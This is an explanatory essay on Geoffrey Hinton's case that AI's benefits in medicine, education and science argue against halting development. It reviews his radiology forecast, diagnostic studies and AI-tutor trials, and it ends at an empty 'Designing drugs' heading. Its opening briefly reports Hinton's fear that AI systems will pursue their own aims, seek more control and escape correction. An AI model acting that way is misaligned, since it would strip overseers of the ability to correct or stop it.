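# Geoffrey Hinton on the benefits of AI in medicine, education and science as reasons against stopping

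## Hinton's argument and what he means by stopping

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who spent most of his career on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simulated neurons. For decades few people expected the approach to work. In 2012 he and two graduate students at the University of Toronto built a network that could identify basic objects in images, and Fortune (2024) describes that breakthrough as the intellectual foundation for many current uses of AI. He then worked at Google for about ten years and left in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without thinking about the effect on the company. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton University. He warns mainly about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own aims and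 people can no longer correct or stop them. He argues that a system that can set its own subgoals will soon find that getting more control helps with almost any goal.

Despite that fear, Hinton has been reluctant to call for an end to AI development. His usual reason is the good that AI can do, above all in medicine but also in education and science. He draws two conclusions from these benefits, that people should not stop developing AI and that they will not, and he often moves from one to the other within a few sentences. Someone could accept either conclusion and reject the other, so it matters which one the benefits support.

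### "Should not" and "will not"

Hinton made the case against stopping most plainly on PBS NewsHour on 5 May 2023, days after he announced he was leaving Google. When Geoff Bennett asked what applications he had had in mind decades earlier, Hinton replied that there were a huge number of good ones, and "that's why it will be a big mistake to stop developing this stuff." In the transcript that Bennett and Cuevas published, he names medicine first, then nanotechnology for solar panels and the prediction of floods and earthquakes. He added the condition that the world should put "more or less equal resources" into making AI more powerful and into keeping it under control. He made the same argument in a tweet that day, which Daniel (2023) quotes in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, writing that there was so much possible benefit that "we should continue to develop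 it", with comparable spending on safety.

When Hinton says AI development will not stop, he is making a forecast. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a New Yorker Radio Hour programme from November 2023, the journalist Joshua Rothman described an ordinary person who sees little personal use for AI and wonders why nobody just unplugs it. Hinton said this was not going to happen because nations compete and no single nation could stop development. He granted that a very powerful world government might manage it, but doubted that even this would be enough, because AI would be too useful, in medicine for instance, and too valuable to any country that wants autonomous weapons.

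He had added a commercial reason that May, at an MIT Technology Review conference. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he thought nobody could stop Google from competing with Microsoft in a capitalist system. The fuller transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future* adds that Google had developed transformers, the network design behind today's chatbots, and kept the results from the public for several years from about 2017, partly to protect its reputation. Hinton said this restraint was possible only while there was a single leader, and that Google had little choice once OpenAI had built similar systems with Microsoft's money and Microsoft had released them.

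Hinton has never set either argument out in order, but his remarks support the following reconstruction.

Why people should not stop developing AI:

1. The benefits of AI in medicine, education and science are large.
2. Getting those benefits requires continued development of more capable AI.
3. People can reduce the risk of losing control while development goes on.

Why people will not stop developing AI:

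1. AI is so useful that people will not give it up.
2. Companies profit from developing it, and a company that stops loses ground to its competitors.
3. Rival states want it for weapons and for national advantage, and no state can make the others stop.

Hinton treats the benefits both as a reason AI development should continue and as a reason it will. The two easily merge, as when he said in an August 2024 keynote that AI would be immensely helpful in healthcare, "which is why its development cannot be stopped". Buntz (2024), in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*, took this as a note of optimism, but read literally it only predicts that development will continue.

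Later evidence can test some of these premises much better than others. Randomised trials, which assign people by chance to use a tool or not, can measure the benefits for patients and pupils. The need for continued development is harder to test but still open to evidence. If most of the gains in a field come from narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task, such as reading scans), its gains are little reason to keep making general systems more capable. The premise about reducing risk is the hardest to test, because no trial can show that people will keep control of systems nobody has built yet. Hinton himself was not sure in May 2023 that there was a solution, but by early 2024 he was saying that people could work out how to make such systems benevolent.

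Nobody has stopped, which fits all three premises of the forecast but doesn't show which matters most. Some evidence suggests that competition leaves room for milder restraint. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a letter about a possible AI slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause". The companies wanted the option to slow down at some point, with a third party's support.

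### "Better off without this"

Hinton has also made statements that are hard to reconcile with the "should not" argument. In the New Yorker interview, just before he explained why development would continue, he told Rothman, "It's not unreasonable to say we'd be better off without this." He compared AI with fossil fuels, saying that people would have been far more primitive without them but that the gain may not have been worth the risk. At the MIT event, he said it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect that anyone would. In the PBS interview that same week, he called stopping a big mistake. In November 2026, according to TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing*, he again suggested that humanity might have done better without the technology.

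The fossil fuel comparison seriously weakens the argument that AI development should continue because of its benefits. People burned coal and oil because they were enormously useful, but that usefulness did not settle whether burning them was wise. If AI is similar, its value to medicine explains why development continues but doesn't show that it should.

One way to reconcile the remarks is that Hinton thinks it may have been better never to build AI, but that now it exists, the sensible course is to develop it carefully. This explains "better off without this" but not the MIT remark, which was about halting further development from then on. A better reading distinguishes between everyone stopping together and one country stopping alone. If everyone stopped, the danger would go away along with the benefits, whereas a country that stopped alone would give up the benefits and still face the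 danger, because others would carry on. Stopping could then be rational for the world but a mistake for any country acting by itself. Most of what Hinton said in 2023 fits this reading, but it makes the claim that development should not stop depend on the prediction that it will not, and on PBS he offered the good applications as a sufficient reason by themselves. It is also quite possible that he had not made up his mind. He told the MIT audience that his view of digital intelligence had changed completely over the previous few months.

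### Stopping, slowing and refusing to build superintelligence

Much of the apparent inconsistency comes from treating three kinds of restraint as one. *Stopping* means ending the development of more capable AI in general, as in Rothman's suggestion of unplugging it. *Slowing* means limiting how fast capabilities improve, so that safety work can keep up. Wood (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton supported a proposal of this kind in September 2026, when he described a warning by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as sensible. The third kind is ordinary regulation. In a 2026 speech covered by Digital Journal (2026), Hinton complained that huge sums were being spent to persuade the public that regulating AI means slowing progress.

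*Refusing to build superintelligence* is a narrower prohibition. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that on 22 October 2025 Hinton joined a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), contrasts this prohibition with slowing AI development and recommends controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, saw the statement as a demand for adequate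 safety measures and denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

Hinton can sign this and still oppose stopping if most of the benefits are available without superintelligence. In 2023 he did not treat that as obvious. He said on PBS that machines more intelligent than people "will be wonderful" and would easily do many things that people find very difficult. A prohibition that can end some day delays those benefits rather than giving them up for good, and the harm from the delay depends on how much medicine and science need superintelligence.

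He also thinks rivalry is a weaker obstacle here. He argues that countries will not cooperate over weapons that give one of them an edge, but that a takeover by machines would be as bad for the Chinese as for the Americans, and that rivals did work together to reduce the chance of a global nuclear war. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). So the argument that people will not stop AI does not automatically apply to superintelligence.

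### Why he did not sign the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 an open letter proposed a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. More than 27,000 people signed it, but Hinton did not. The pause would have halted work only on the most advanced systems and only for a time, so its effect would have been closer to slowing AI development than stopping it. Hinton tended to discuss the proposal as though it were a call to stop, and at the MIT event he said it was silly to sign petitions asking for that.

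Early on, Hinton objected that a pause could not work. He told NPR that the research "will happen in China if it doesn't happen here" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". He gave a fuller answer at a Toronto event in early 2024, described in IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*. He agreed that AI was certainly moving too fast, but said "I don't think we're going to solve it by slowing down". This was his key reason for not signing. He said there was too much money to be made from going fast, and cited OpenAI, where in his view people had tried to slow things in a situation slanted entirely towards safety "and profits still won". He was presumably referring to the board's failed attempt to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He also thought the important question was how to make AI benevolent, not how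 fast to develop it, and that slowing down would not answer it by itself.

Hinton gave the benefits as his reason for continuing to develop AI, but his reasons for refusing to sign concerned feasibility and which problem needed solving, not medicine or education. His refusal is therefore poor evidence that he thought a six-month delay would hold back medical progress too much. Because his objection was partly about feasibility, it could also weaken as politics changed, and his support for Amodei in 2026 suggests that it did.

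### Pooled experience

Hinton is optimistic about AI doctors and tutors because one AI system can learn from far more cases than any person could meet in a lifetime.

It depends on what learning is in a neural network. Hinton's example is a network that looks at a picture of a bird and gives a probability of 0.5 that it is a bird. The training procedure works out, for every connection in the network, which small change in strength would push that answer up to 0.501. The full set of these directions is called a gradient. Training consists of computing gradients and making small changes, over and over. With many copies of the network it goes like this:

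1. Engineers make identical copies of one network, say 10,000 of them, all with the same connection strengths.
2. Each copy processes a different part of the data.
3. Each copy computes the changes that would improve its answers on its own part.
4. The copies exchange these proposed changes and average them.
5. Every copy applies the same average change, so all of them remain identical, and each now reflects data that it never processed.

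In symbols, if *w* stands for the connection strengths, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ for the gradients from *n* copies (each pointing towards greater error) and *η* for a small step size, then

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

People cannot share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because every brain is wired differently and one person's strengths would be useless to anyone else. They have to talk and write instead, which Hinton calls a long and painful way to pass on quantum mechanics. He told his 2024 audience that if people could average gradients, everyone in the room could take a different course and all of them would know everything.

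He applies the idea to doctors and tutors because both have to work out what is going on with one person by comparison with many earlier ones, and neither sees unusual cases often in a single career. An AI family doctor could learn from the records of hundreds of millions of patients. In an undated interview, Valence's *What Leaders Need to Understand About AI*, Hinton describes teaching in nearly the same terms, as "individual therapy for misunderstandings". A system that has seen thousands or millions of people learn a subject will recognise how a particular pupil has gone wrong and have an example ready that corrects the misunderstanding. If one pupil in 10,000 makes a certain mistake in algebra, a teacher with 3,000 pupils over a career will probably never see it, while records of a million pupils would contain about a hundred instances.

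Hinton told Rothman that the ability of digital systems to share knowledge so much better than people also made him feel he had to speak out about a takeover. Pooling knowledge works just as well in a network that only reads scans, so its benefits may not have to come with that danger. Hinton's separate case for general systems is about efficiency. In the Valence interview, he says that many small specialised networks are quite sensible when there are enormous amounts of data, but that with less data it is usually better to train one network on everything and then adjust it for each field, because different tasks have things in common. How far medicine and teaching need general AI therefore depends partly on how much data each of them has.

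Pooling also doesn't produce the data. Other copies learn from a patient seen in one clinic only if somebody collects the record, including how the patient fared, and trains the network on it. An AI tutor would need records of which explanations cleared up which misunderstandings, and few schools have ever kept them.

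## Medical diagnosis and the AI family doctor

Medicine is usually Hinton's first example of the good that AI can do. The cardiologist Eric Topol (2026) quotes him in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* as saying that "almost everything it's going to do there is going to be good". Hinton also has personal reasons for citing medicine. While he still worked at Google, he said in an interview for the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* that he had seen the inadequacies of current technology at first hand. His first wife had died of ovarian cancer, and his second wife was seriously ill with another cancer.

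Hinton's main medical claim is about AI family doctors. On PBS in 2023, he asked whether people would rather have a doctor who has seen a few thousand patients or one who has seen a few hundred million, including many with the same rare disease. By the time RNZ (2025) quoted him, he had added that the AI doctor would know the patient's genome and remember every test result.

For rare diseases, the case for such pooled experience is simple arithmetic. The number of cases a doctor can expect to see is the number of patients multiplied by the share of people who have the disease. For a disease that affects 1 person in 100,000:

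- A doctor with 5,000 patients expects 0.05 cases, so about 19 in 20 such doctors never meet the disease.
- A doctor with 100,000 patients, which is more than Hinton thinks any family doctor sees in a lifetime, expects one case. By chance, about 37% of such doctors would still see none.
- A system that learns from 100 million patients expects 1,000 cases.

The example assumes that the records are right. If doctors missed the disease in 800 of those 1,000 people, the system gets 200 correctly labelled cases and 800 that point it towards the wrong answer. The example also assumes that doctors learn only from their own patients, but they also read textbooks, look things up and refer people to specialists.

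Even with perfect records, an AI system would raise many false alarms for rare diseases. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 100,000 people, and the system catches 99% of people who have it and clears 99% of people who don't. Among 100 million people, it would raise 990 correct alarms and about a million false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be correct. A doctor avoids this problem by examining the patient and asking questions. If the answers raise the chance of the disease to 1 in 100, half of the same system's alarms would be correct. Much of a family doctor's skill therefore lies in getting information that isn't in any record yet.

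Nobody has yet built the doctor Hinton describes. Topol and the investor Kai-Fu Lee have proposed a global store of health data on billions of people, but Topol writes that none exists. The nearest thing he describes is Delphi-2M, a model that predicts a person's diseases over the next twenty years. Its developers built and checked it on the records of 400,000 people in Britain and nearly two million in Denmark. Today's chatbots learned most of their medicine from written text, so their scores on diagnostic tests are weak evidence of what hundreds of millions of patient records would add.

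### The radiology forecast

Hinton has made one medical forecast specific enough to check. At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might take ten years, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

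Even the ten years have now passed, and hospitals still want radiologists. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. The American College of Radiology expects the supply to grow by another 26% over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. These figures are not a national count, but other evidence is consistent with them. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. A trainee doctor wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that the shortage was the largest in history, and that predictions like Hinton's had led at least a few acquaintances to choose other careers. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) puts the San Francisco Bay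 Area's shortage of imaging technologists at 600. Technologists operate the scanners but don't interpret the images, so their shortage is weak evidence about radiologists, though it is consistent with growing demand for scans.

AI did change radiologists' work. By May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 1,000 medical uses of AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. A Mayo Clinic tool measures kidney volume, which a radiologist there used to do largely by hand, and saves her 15 to 30 minutes each time. Hinton had predicted this kind of use in his Toronto interview, saying that radiologists measure an irregular tumour in slightly different ways and that a computer would at least be consistent.

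The radiologists kept their jobs partly because most of these tools look for only one thing. Gans, an economist who heard the 2016 talk, points out that such a system answers a list of separate questions, and that many of those questions lack enough well-classified images to learn from. This limit may be weakening. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in September that *Science* had published a paper on an expert-level system for medical images in general, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy (*Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science*, 2026).

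Radiologists also advise surgeons, talk to patients and work out what a finding means for someone with a particular history. John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told The Pennsylvania Gazette for its article *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters understood computer vision but not radiology. There is also a legal obstacle, since Fortune notes that it is unclear how AI could be held responsible for a missed diagnosis.

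Hinton has corrected the forecast several times, not always in the same direction. In May 2025 he told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong on timing but not on direction. He expected "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most images within a few years. That same month he told a Berlin audience that AI would be able to replace radiologists in about five years, though the doctors would be doing other things, as heise online reported. In January 2026, according to a summary of his BBC Newsnight interview, he said he was off by a factor of two, or perhaps three, which would move the date to between 2026 and 2031.

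He gave the fullest correction in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). His first mistake was about demand. If AI halves the time each scan takes and cheaper scans lead hospitals to do twice as many, they need as many radiologists as before. His second mistake was to model the whole profession on a former student who had a medical degree, didn't much like people, and had become a radiologist who only interpreted scans. Hinton therefore thought image analysis was all radiologists did, which explains why he could say he had meant only image analysis when his advice was to stop training radiologists altogether.

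Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans was premature, and his advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. Had medical schools followed it, today's shortage of radiologists would be worse. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but says he does not know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer. But AI makes some mistakes that people would not, as the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Smithsonian Magazine. Somebody has to catch them, and Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

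### Doctors alone, AI alone and both together

In the June 2025 Valence interview, Hinton said that doctors got 40% of difficult diagnoses right, an AI system got 50%, and the two together got 60%. He explained that doctors often go wrong by not thinking of a possibility, and that the AI system's list reminds them of it. He did not name the study and described it only as a paper from more than a year earlier.

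The closest match is *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025). A first version came out in December 2023, which fits his description. The researchers tested AMIE, a language model Google had optimised for diagnosis, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty doctors took part, and two read each case. Each doctor first wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the patient's illness. One of the two, chosen at random, then revised the list using search engines and ordinary medical references, while the other used those and AMIE. The percentages below show how often the right diagnosis was among the first ten on the list, and how often it came first.

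| | In the first ten | At the top |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

Hinton is right that AI helped the doctors, and the study also supports his explanation. After doctors used AMIE, 73 of their lists gained the right diagnosis and 11 lost it. With search alone, 37 lists gained it and 12 lost it. But AMIE scored higher by itself than the doctors who used it, so Hinton's last two figures are in the wrong order for this study. A doctor who copied AMIE's list would have scored about 59%. AMIE also helped doctors think of the right disease much more than it helped them choose it. Its advantage over search nearly disappeared at the top of the list, where AMIE raised the doctors' score to 25.2% and search raised it to 24.3%.

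Hinton may have been thinking of another paper or misremembering this one. His figures are possible in principle but would be hard for a doctor to achieve. If the doctor and the AI system make their mistakes independently, both are right in 20% of cases, only the doctor in 20%, only the AI system in 30%, and neither in 30%. To reach 60% together, they must choose the right answer in four out of five cases where only one of them is right. But when Parker Mitchell, Valence's chief executive, asked what should happen if the two disagree, Hinton said he would trust the AI. A doctor who always did that would score 50%, the same as the AI system alone.

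An earlier trial had found a larger gap. New Savanna's *It will be interesting to see how AI affects medical practice* (2024) quotes the *New York Times* on a study in which 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written case reports. Doctors who could use ChatGPT-4 did only slightly better than those who could not, while ChatGPT-4 alone averaged 90% and beat both groups. One likely cause, which Mitchell described to Hinton, is that confident doctors keep their own diagnosis when they disagree with the AI system. Hinton replied that this showed more about human nature than about the best strategy. He may be right, but in both studies the doctors who used AI scored below the AI system alone, so the advantage he claims for doctors and AI working together depends on doctors learning to use it better.

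AI systems have since improved on this kind of test. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 cases from the same journal. The model listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of them and put it first in 52%. The cases and judges differed from those in the AMIE study, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

All these cases share a weakness as a test of a family doctor. By the time a case reaches a journal, somebody has already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided which facts to write down. McDuff and colleagues call the cases diagnostic puzzles and are very cautious about using AMIE without a doctor. In a newer study, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 general-purpose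 models in 2025 on 29 standardised cases, giving them the facts in stages. According to HealthDay (2026), the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at producing the list of possibilities. This is a problem for Hinton's argument, because he thinks that list is exactly what AI contributes. The newest models may do better, but the pattern suggests that these did best once somebody else had gathered the facts.

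### Trials in clinics and screening

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from medical images. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists read breast scans from more than 100,000 women, with or without AI. Topol reports that radiologists using AI found about 30% more cancers and 25% more invasive tumours. He also cites forty randomised trials in which AI helped doctors find over 20% more growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. David Naylor, a physician who worked with Hinton on two articles about medical AI, had told the University of Toronto that such tools were not really suited to randomised trials. Researchers have since run dozens of them, and the results are better evidence for Hinton's optimism than anything he had in 2016.

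However, finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives. Some of the extra tumours would have grown too slowly to harm anyone, and treating them does harm without benefit. The number of invasive tumours is more encouraging because these are more likely to be dangerous, but only later counts of advanced cancers and deaths can show how much the women benefit.

The Kenyan trial comes closest to a family doctor's work. At fifteen primary care clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, clinicians used an AI tool that advised them during consultations. Topol writes that the tool reduced errors in both diagnosis and treatment over nearly 40,000 visits. The clinicians had to question and examine ordinary patients, so the trial was a much more realistic test than a journal's puzzles. It supports Hinton's claim that AI can make family doctors better. It does not test his stronger comparison,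 in which the patient chooses between a human doctor and an AI one, because a clinician saw every patient. The fall in errors also does not show by itself how many people recovered sooner.

Researchers have tested AI without a clinician mainly in simulations. In one study Topol describes, actors played patients in 150 scenarios, and the AI system did better than clinicians on 30 of 32 tasks. This is some evidence that AI can ask good questions, but physically examining an actor would not reveal the illness being played, and Topol says the study does not represent real practice. He judges that language models are not yet ready for broad medical use, and says there is no objective data on the benefits and harms when patients consult them directly. Hinton's central claim therefore remains untested. His more modest forecast, that AI would regularly provide second opinions within 10 to 15 years,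 looks more likely to prove correct. He made it to Topol in 2023, according to ICT&health's *Nobel Prize for AI* (2024), and the Nairobi clinics were already using something similar.

The possible gain is large. Topol cites an estimate by researchers at Johns Hopkins University that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year, not counting errors in treatment. If AI prevented a tenth of that harm, it would spare about 80,000 people a year in the United States alone. But the estimate covers all serious harm from diagnostic errors, not just the part that AI could prevent. A better diagnosis doesn't help a patient if nobody reads the test result, or if the disease has no good treatment even when doctors catch it early.

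This gain depends on developing more capable AI for some tasks more than others. Screening and colonoscopy use narrow AI, which hospitals could keep adopting even if work on general systems stopped. The AI family doctor relies on general language models to take a history and weigh many possible diseases, and these models have become better at diagnosis as they have become more capable. On 70 of the journal's cases, GPT-4 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one 72.9% of the time, compared with 88.6% for o1-preview. Hinton's premise that the benefits require continued development is therefore weak for reading scans and much stronger for the AI family doctor, though the family doctor has the least evidence from real patients.

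## Personal tutors, drug design and scientific research

Researchers have already tested AI tutors on thousands of students, whereas nobody has yet tried an AI family doctor on ordinary patients without a clinician. Hinton's belief in tutors goes back to his schooldays. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he recalls that his father made him study German, expecting it to be the language of science. He did badly until his parents hired a private tutor, and "pretty soon I was top of the class in German". He expects AI tutors to make educational opportunities more equal, because mostly richer families have been able to afford private tutors, though he thinks AI will widen the gap between rich and poor overall.

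In his 2025 interview with Valence, Hinton said that people learn about twice as fast with a tutor as in a classroom, because a tutor holds their attention and can spot and correct their mistakes. He guessed that AI tutors would be three or four times as efficient as a classroom because they could draw on the experience of all the learners in their data. He expected really good ones within ten years, or twenty if he was wrong by a factor of two. According to Business Today's *'Four times better'* (2025), he had made the same comparison that April and said it might be bad news for universities, though he still thought they would be needed for research.

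Hinton also thinks it matters that a tutor can respond to what a child is thinking at that moment. *Dr. Geoffrey Hinton on how AI can support children's learning* (King and Barkhouse, 2026) reports that he told a Toronto panel that an intelligence able to do this could expand the child's thinking. As an example, he said that when something interests him, he asks a chatbot and it tells him the answer. A teacher with thirty pupils can rarely do that for each of them, though the argument depends on children asking questions.

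### Where "twice as fast" comes from

Hinton named no source for the figure. He said only that he remembered the number well and had seen it quoted elsewhere. The usual source for large claims about tutoring is a 1984 essay by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who wrote that tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, so Bloom's figure describes how far ahead the tutored pupils finished, not how fast they learned. If scores follow a bell curve, and Φ(*d*) is the share of pupils who score less than *d* standard deviations above the average, then:

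- Φ(2) = 0.977, so a gain of two standard deviations lifts an average pupil to about the 98th percentile.
- Φ(0.3) = 0.618, so a gain of 0.3 lifts the same pupil to about the 62nd.

Modern evidence is much closer to the smaller gain. According to Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, Bloom relied on experiments by two of his doctoral students, in which children learned probability or map-making for three weeks. The tutored children finished two standard deviations ahead of those in ordinary classes, but the tests covered only those unfamiliar topics, and the tutored children also got extra quizzes and corrections. Another group got the quizzes and corrections without a tutor and finished about 1.1 standard deviations ahead, which leaves roughly 0.9 for the tutoring. Nobody has replicated the full effect. A 1982 review of 65 studies found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, and a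 2020 review of 96 studies found 0.37. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a 2024 version of the 2020 review that puts the average at 0.29.

Converting these effects into speeds requires knowing how much pupils learn in an ordinary year. Education Next equates two standard deviations with about five years of learning in middle and high school, or 0.4 standard deviations a year. A tutor who adds 0.3 over a year would raise that to 0.7, making learning 1.75 times as fast, so Hinton's figure is not absurd for teenagers. It looks worse for young children, who learn more each year. If a child normally gains one standard deviation, the same tutor makes learning only 1.3 times as fast. Tutoring is also often added to regular lessons, so part of the gain may come from extra hours rather than faster learning.

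On the same rough scale, an AI tutor that made teenagers learn three or four times as fast would add 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations in a year, enough to lift an average pupil to between the 79th and 88th percentiles.

### Trials of AI tutors

The result closest to Hinton's forecast comes from a Harvard trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) with 194 students in an introductory physics course. Each student had one lesson in an active-learning class and another with an AI tutor designed for the course, in random order. Median learning gains were more than twice as high with the AI tutor, according to Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*. Students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with an hour in class. This is impressive because the tutor was compared with good teaching rather than a dull lecture. But the trial covered two lessons,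 with a test straight after each, and Kestin warns that students who learn and take tests under similar conditions can develop "brittle knowledge" that they cannot apply elsewhere.

Contractor and Reyes measured speed more directly, because their students all had the same time limit. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group with access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher, and a week later it was still 0.21 ahead. Studying without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, so access to AI made learning about 1.3 times as fast. Only about 70% of the group with access used it. If the whole gain came from those students, they learned about 1.4 times as fast. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other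 studies of AI and learning and found an average effect of 0.19.

AI can also make students learn less. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey on mathematics. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. *The Unresolved Tension Between AI and Learning* (Cohen, 2025) reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot did about 50% better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse once they had to work alone. Cohen credits the version that gave hints with better long-term learning. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes it more cautiously as having avoided the harm. That is closer to the result, because pupils who used it did 127% better in practice but scored about the same as pupils without AI on the later exam.

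How students use AI probably explains much of this. Contractor and Reyes read their students' chat logs and found that 9% of those who used AI had it do the work for them. Graders rated these students' essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the advantage had disappeared a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. This is not strong evidence by itself, because the group was small and its members chose to use AI this way, but experiments that steer learners away from getting answers mostly support the same explanation.

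Hinton gave a similar warning in an interview on 6 October 2026, which the Chinese outlet Huxiu summarised in *AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026). According to the summary, AI can be a powerful teaching tool, but students who rely on it too much for answers will lose the ability to judge and reason independently. Children who spend a long time with an AI system that always gives way may also become worse at handling conflict. His warning about relying on AI is in some tension with his own pleasure in getting instant answers from a chatbot. But he already knows how to check an answer, while a child may be using the chatbot to avoid learning how.

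*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the best large result of 2026. The researchers helped instructors design AI tools for their own courses and randomly assigned each class to start at once or a term later. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to about the 63rd percentile, though the uncertainty is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. Some instructors built tutors that asked guiding questions, while others built simulations or tools for finding course material, and the trial was too small to show which worked. It is good evidence that AI can help when a teacher plans its use, but much weaker evidence that an AI tutor can help when it replaces the teacher.

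Results in ordinary schools have been less encouraging. Hinton had named Khan Academy, a nonprofit that provides online lessons, as another supporter of tutors for everyone. Oreopoulos and Low tested its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Pupils who were behind in mathematics used it during daily remedial sessions, while other year groups kept their usual remedial teaching and software. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Khan Academy emphasises the estimated gain for a full year of active participation, which was 0.14, and notes that many pupils in the comparison group were using other educational software. A gain of 0.14 would still move an average pupil only to about the 56th percentile, and Oreopoulos and Low found that Khan Academy practice without AI produces similar gains.

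Nearly all pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student can use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way". This is a serious problem for Hinton's explanation of why tutors work, because a human tutor notices that a child is stuck and steps in, while Khanmigo mostly responded only when asked. Khan Academy has since redesigned it to start automatically during practice, so future versions may do better. The programme cost about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars, so the programme delivered perhaps a fifth of the benefit for less than a hundredth of the price.

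### Alpha School

Hinton has also praised Alpha School, an American chain of private schools that gives AI a much larger role. Its pupils learn core subjects from AI software for about two hours a day and spend the rest of the day on workshops and projects. In the school's own publicity, Content Engine's *Alpha School Recognized by Nobel Laureate and ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton*, he calls its approach "forward-thinking" and "promising", and says that projects and social interactions are a much better use of teachers' time than routine work. Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026) reports that the chain planned to grow from a dozen campuses to about 50 in the 2026 school year, with tuition of $45,000 to $75,000.

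There is no good independent evidence that the method works. Alpha publishes strong scores on a widely used test but has not released the underlying data. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop that testing system, told Scientific American that the scores may reflect who attends the school rather than what happens there. Justin Reich of MIT similarly thinks Alpha should compare its pupils with those at other elite private schools, not with children in very difficult circumstances (Daniel, 2026, *‘What if I told you this school had no teachers?’*). Alpha has begun testing versions of its model in three public schools, in Houston and in Springfield, Massachusetts. Those results should be more informative, especially if the schools assign pupils at random. At current prices, the main campuses also fall far short of Hinton's hope that AI will give poorer children the help his parents bought for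 him.

### Designing drugs

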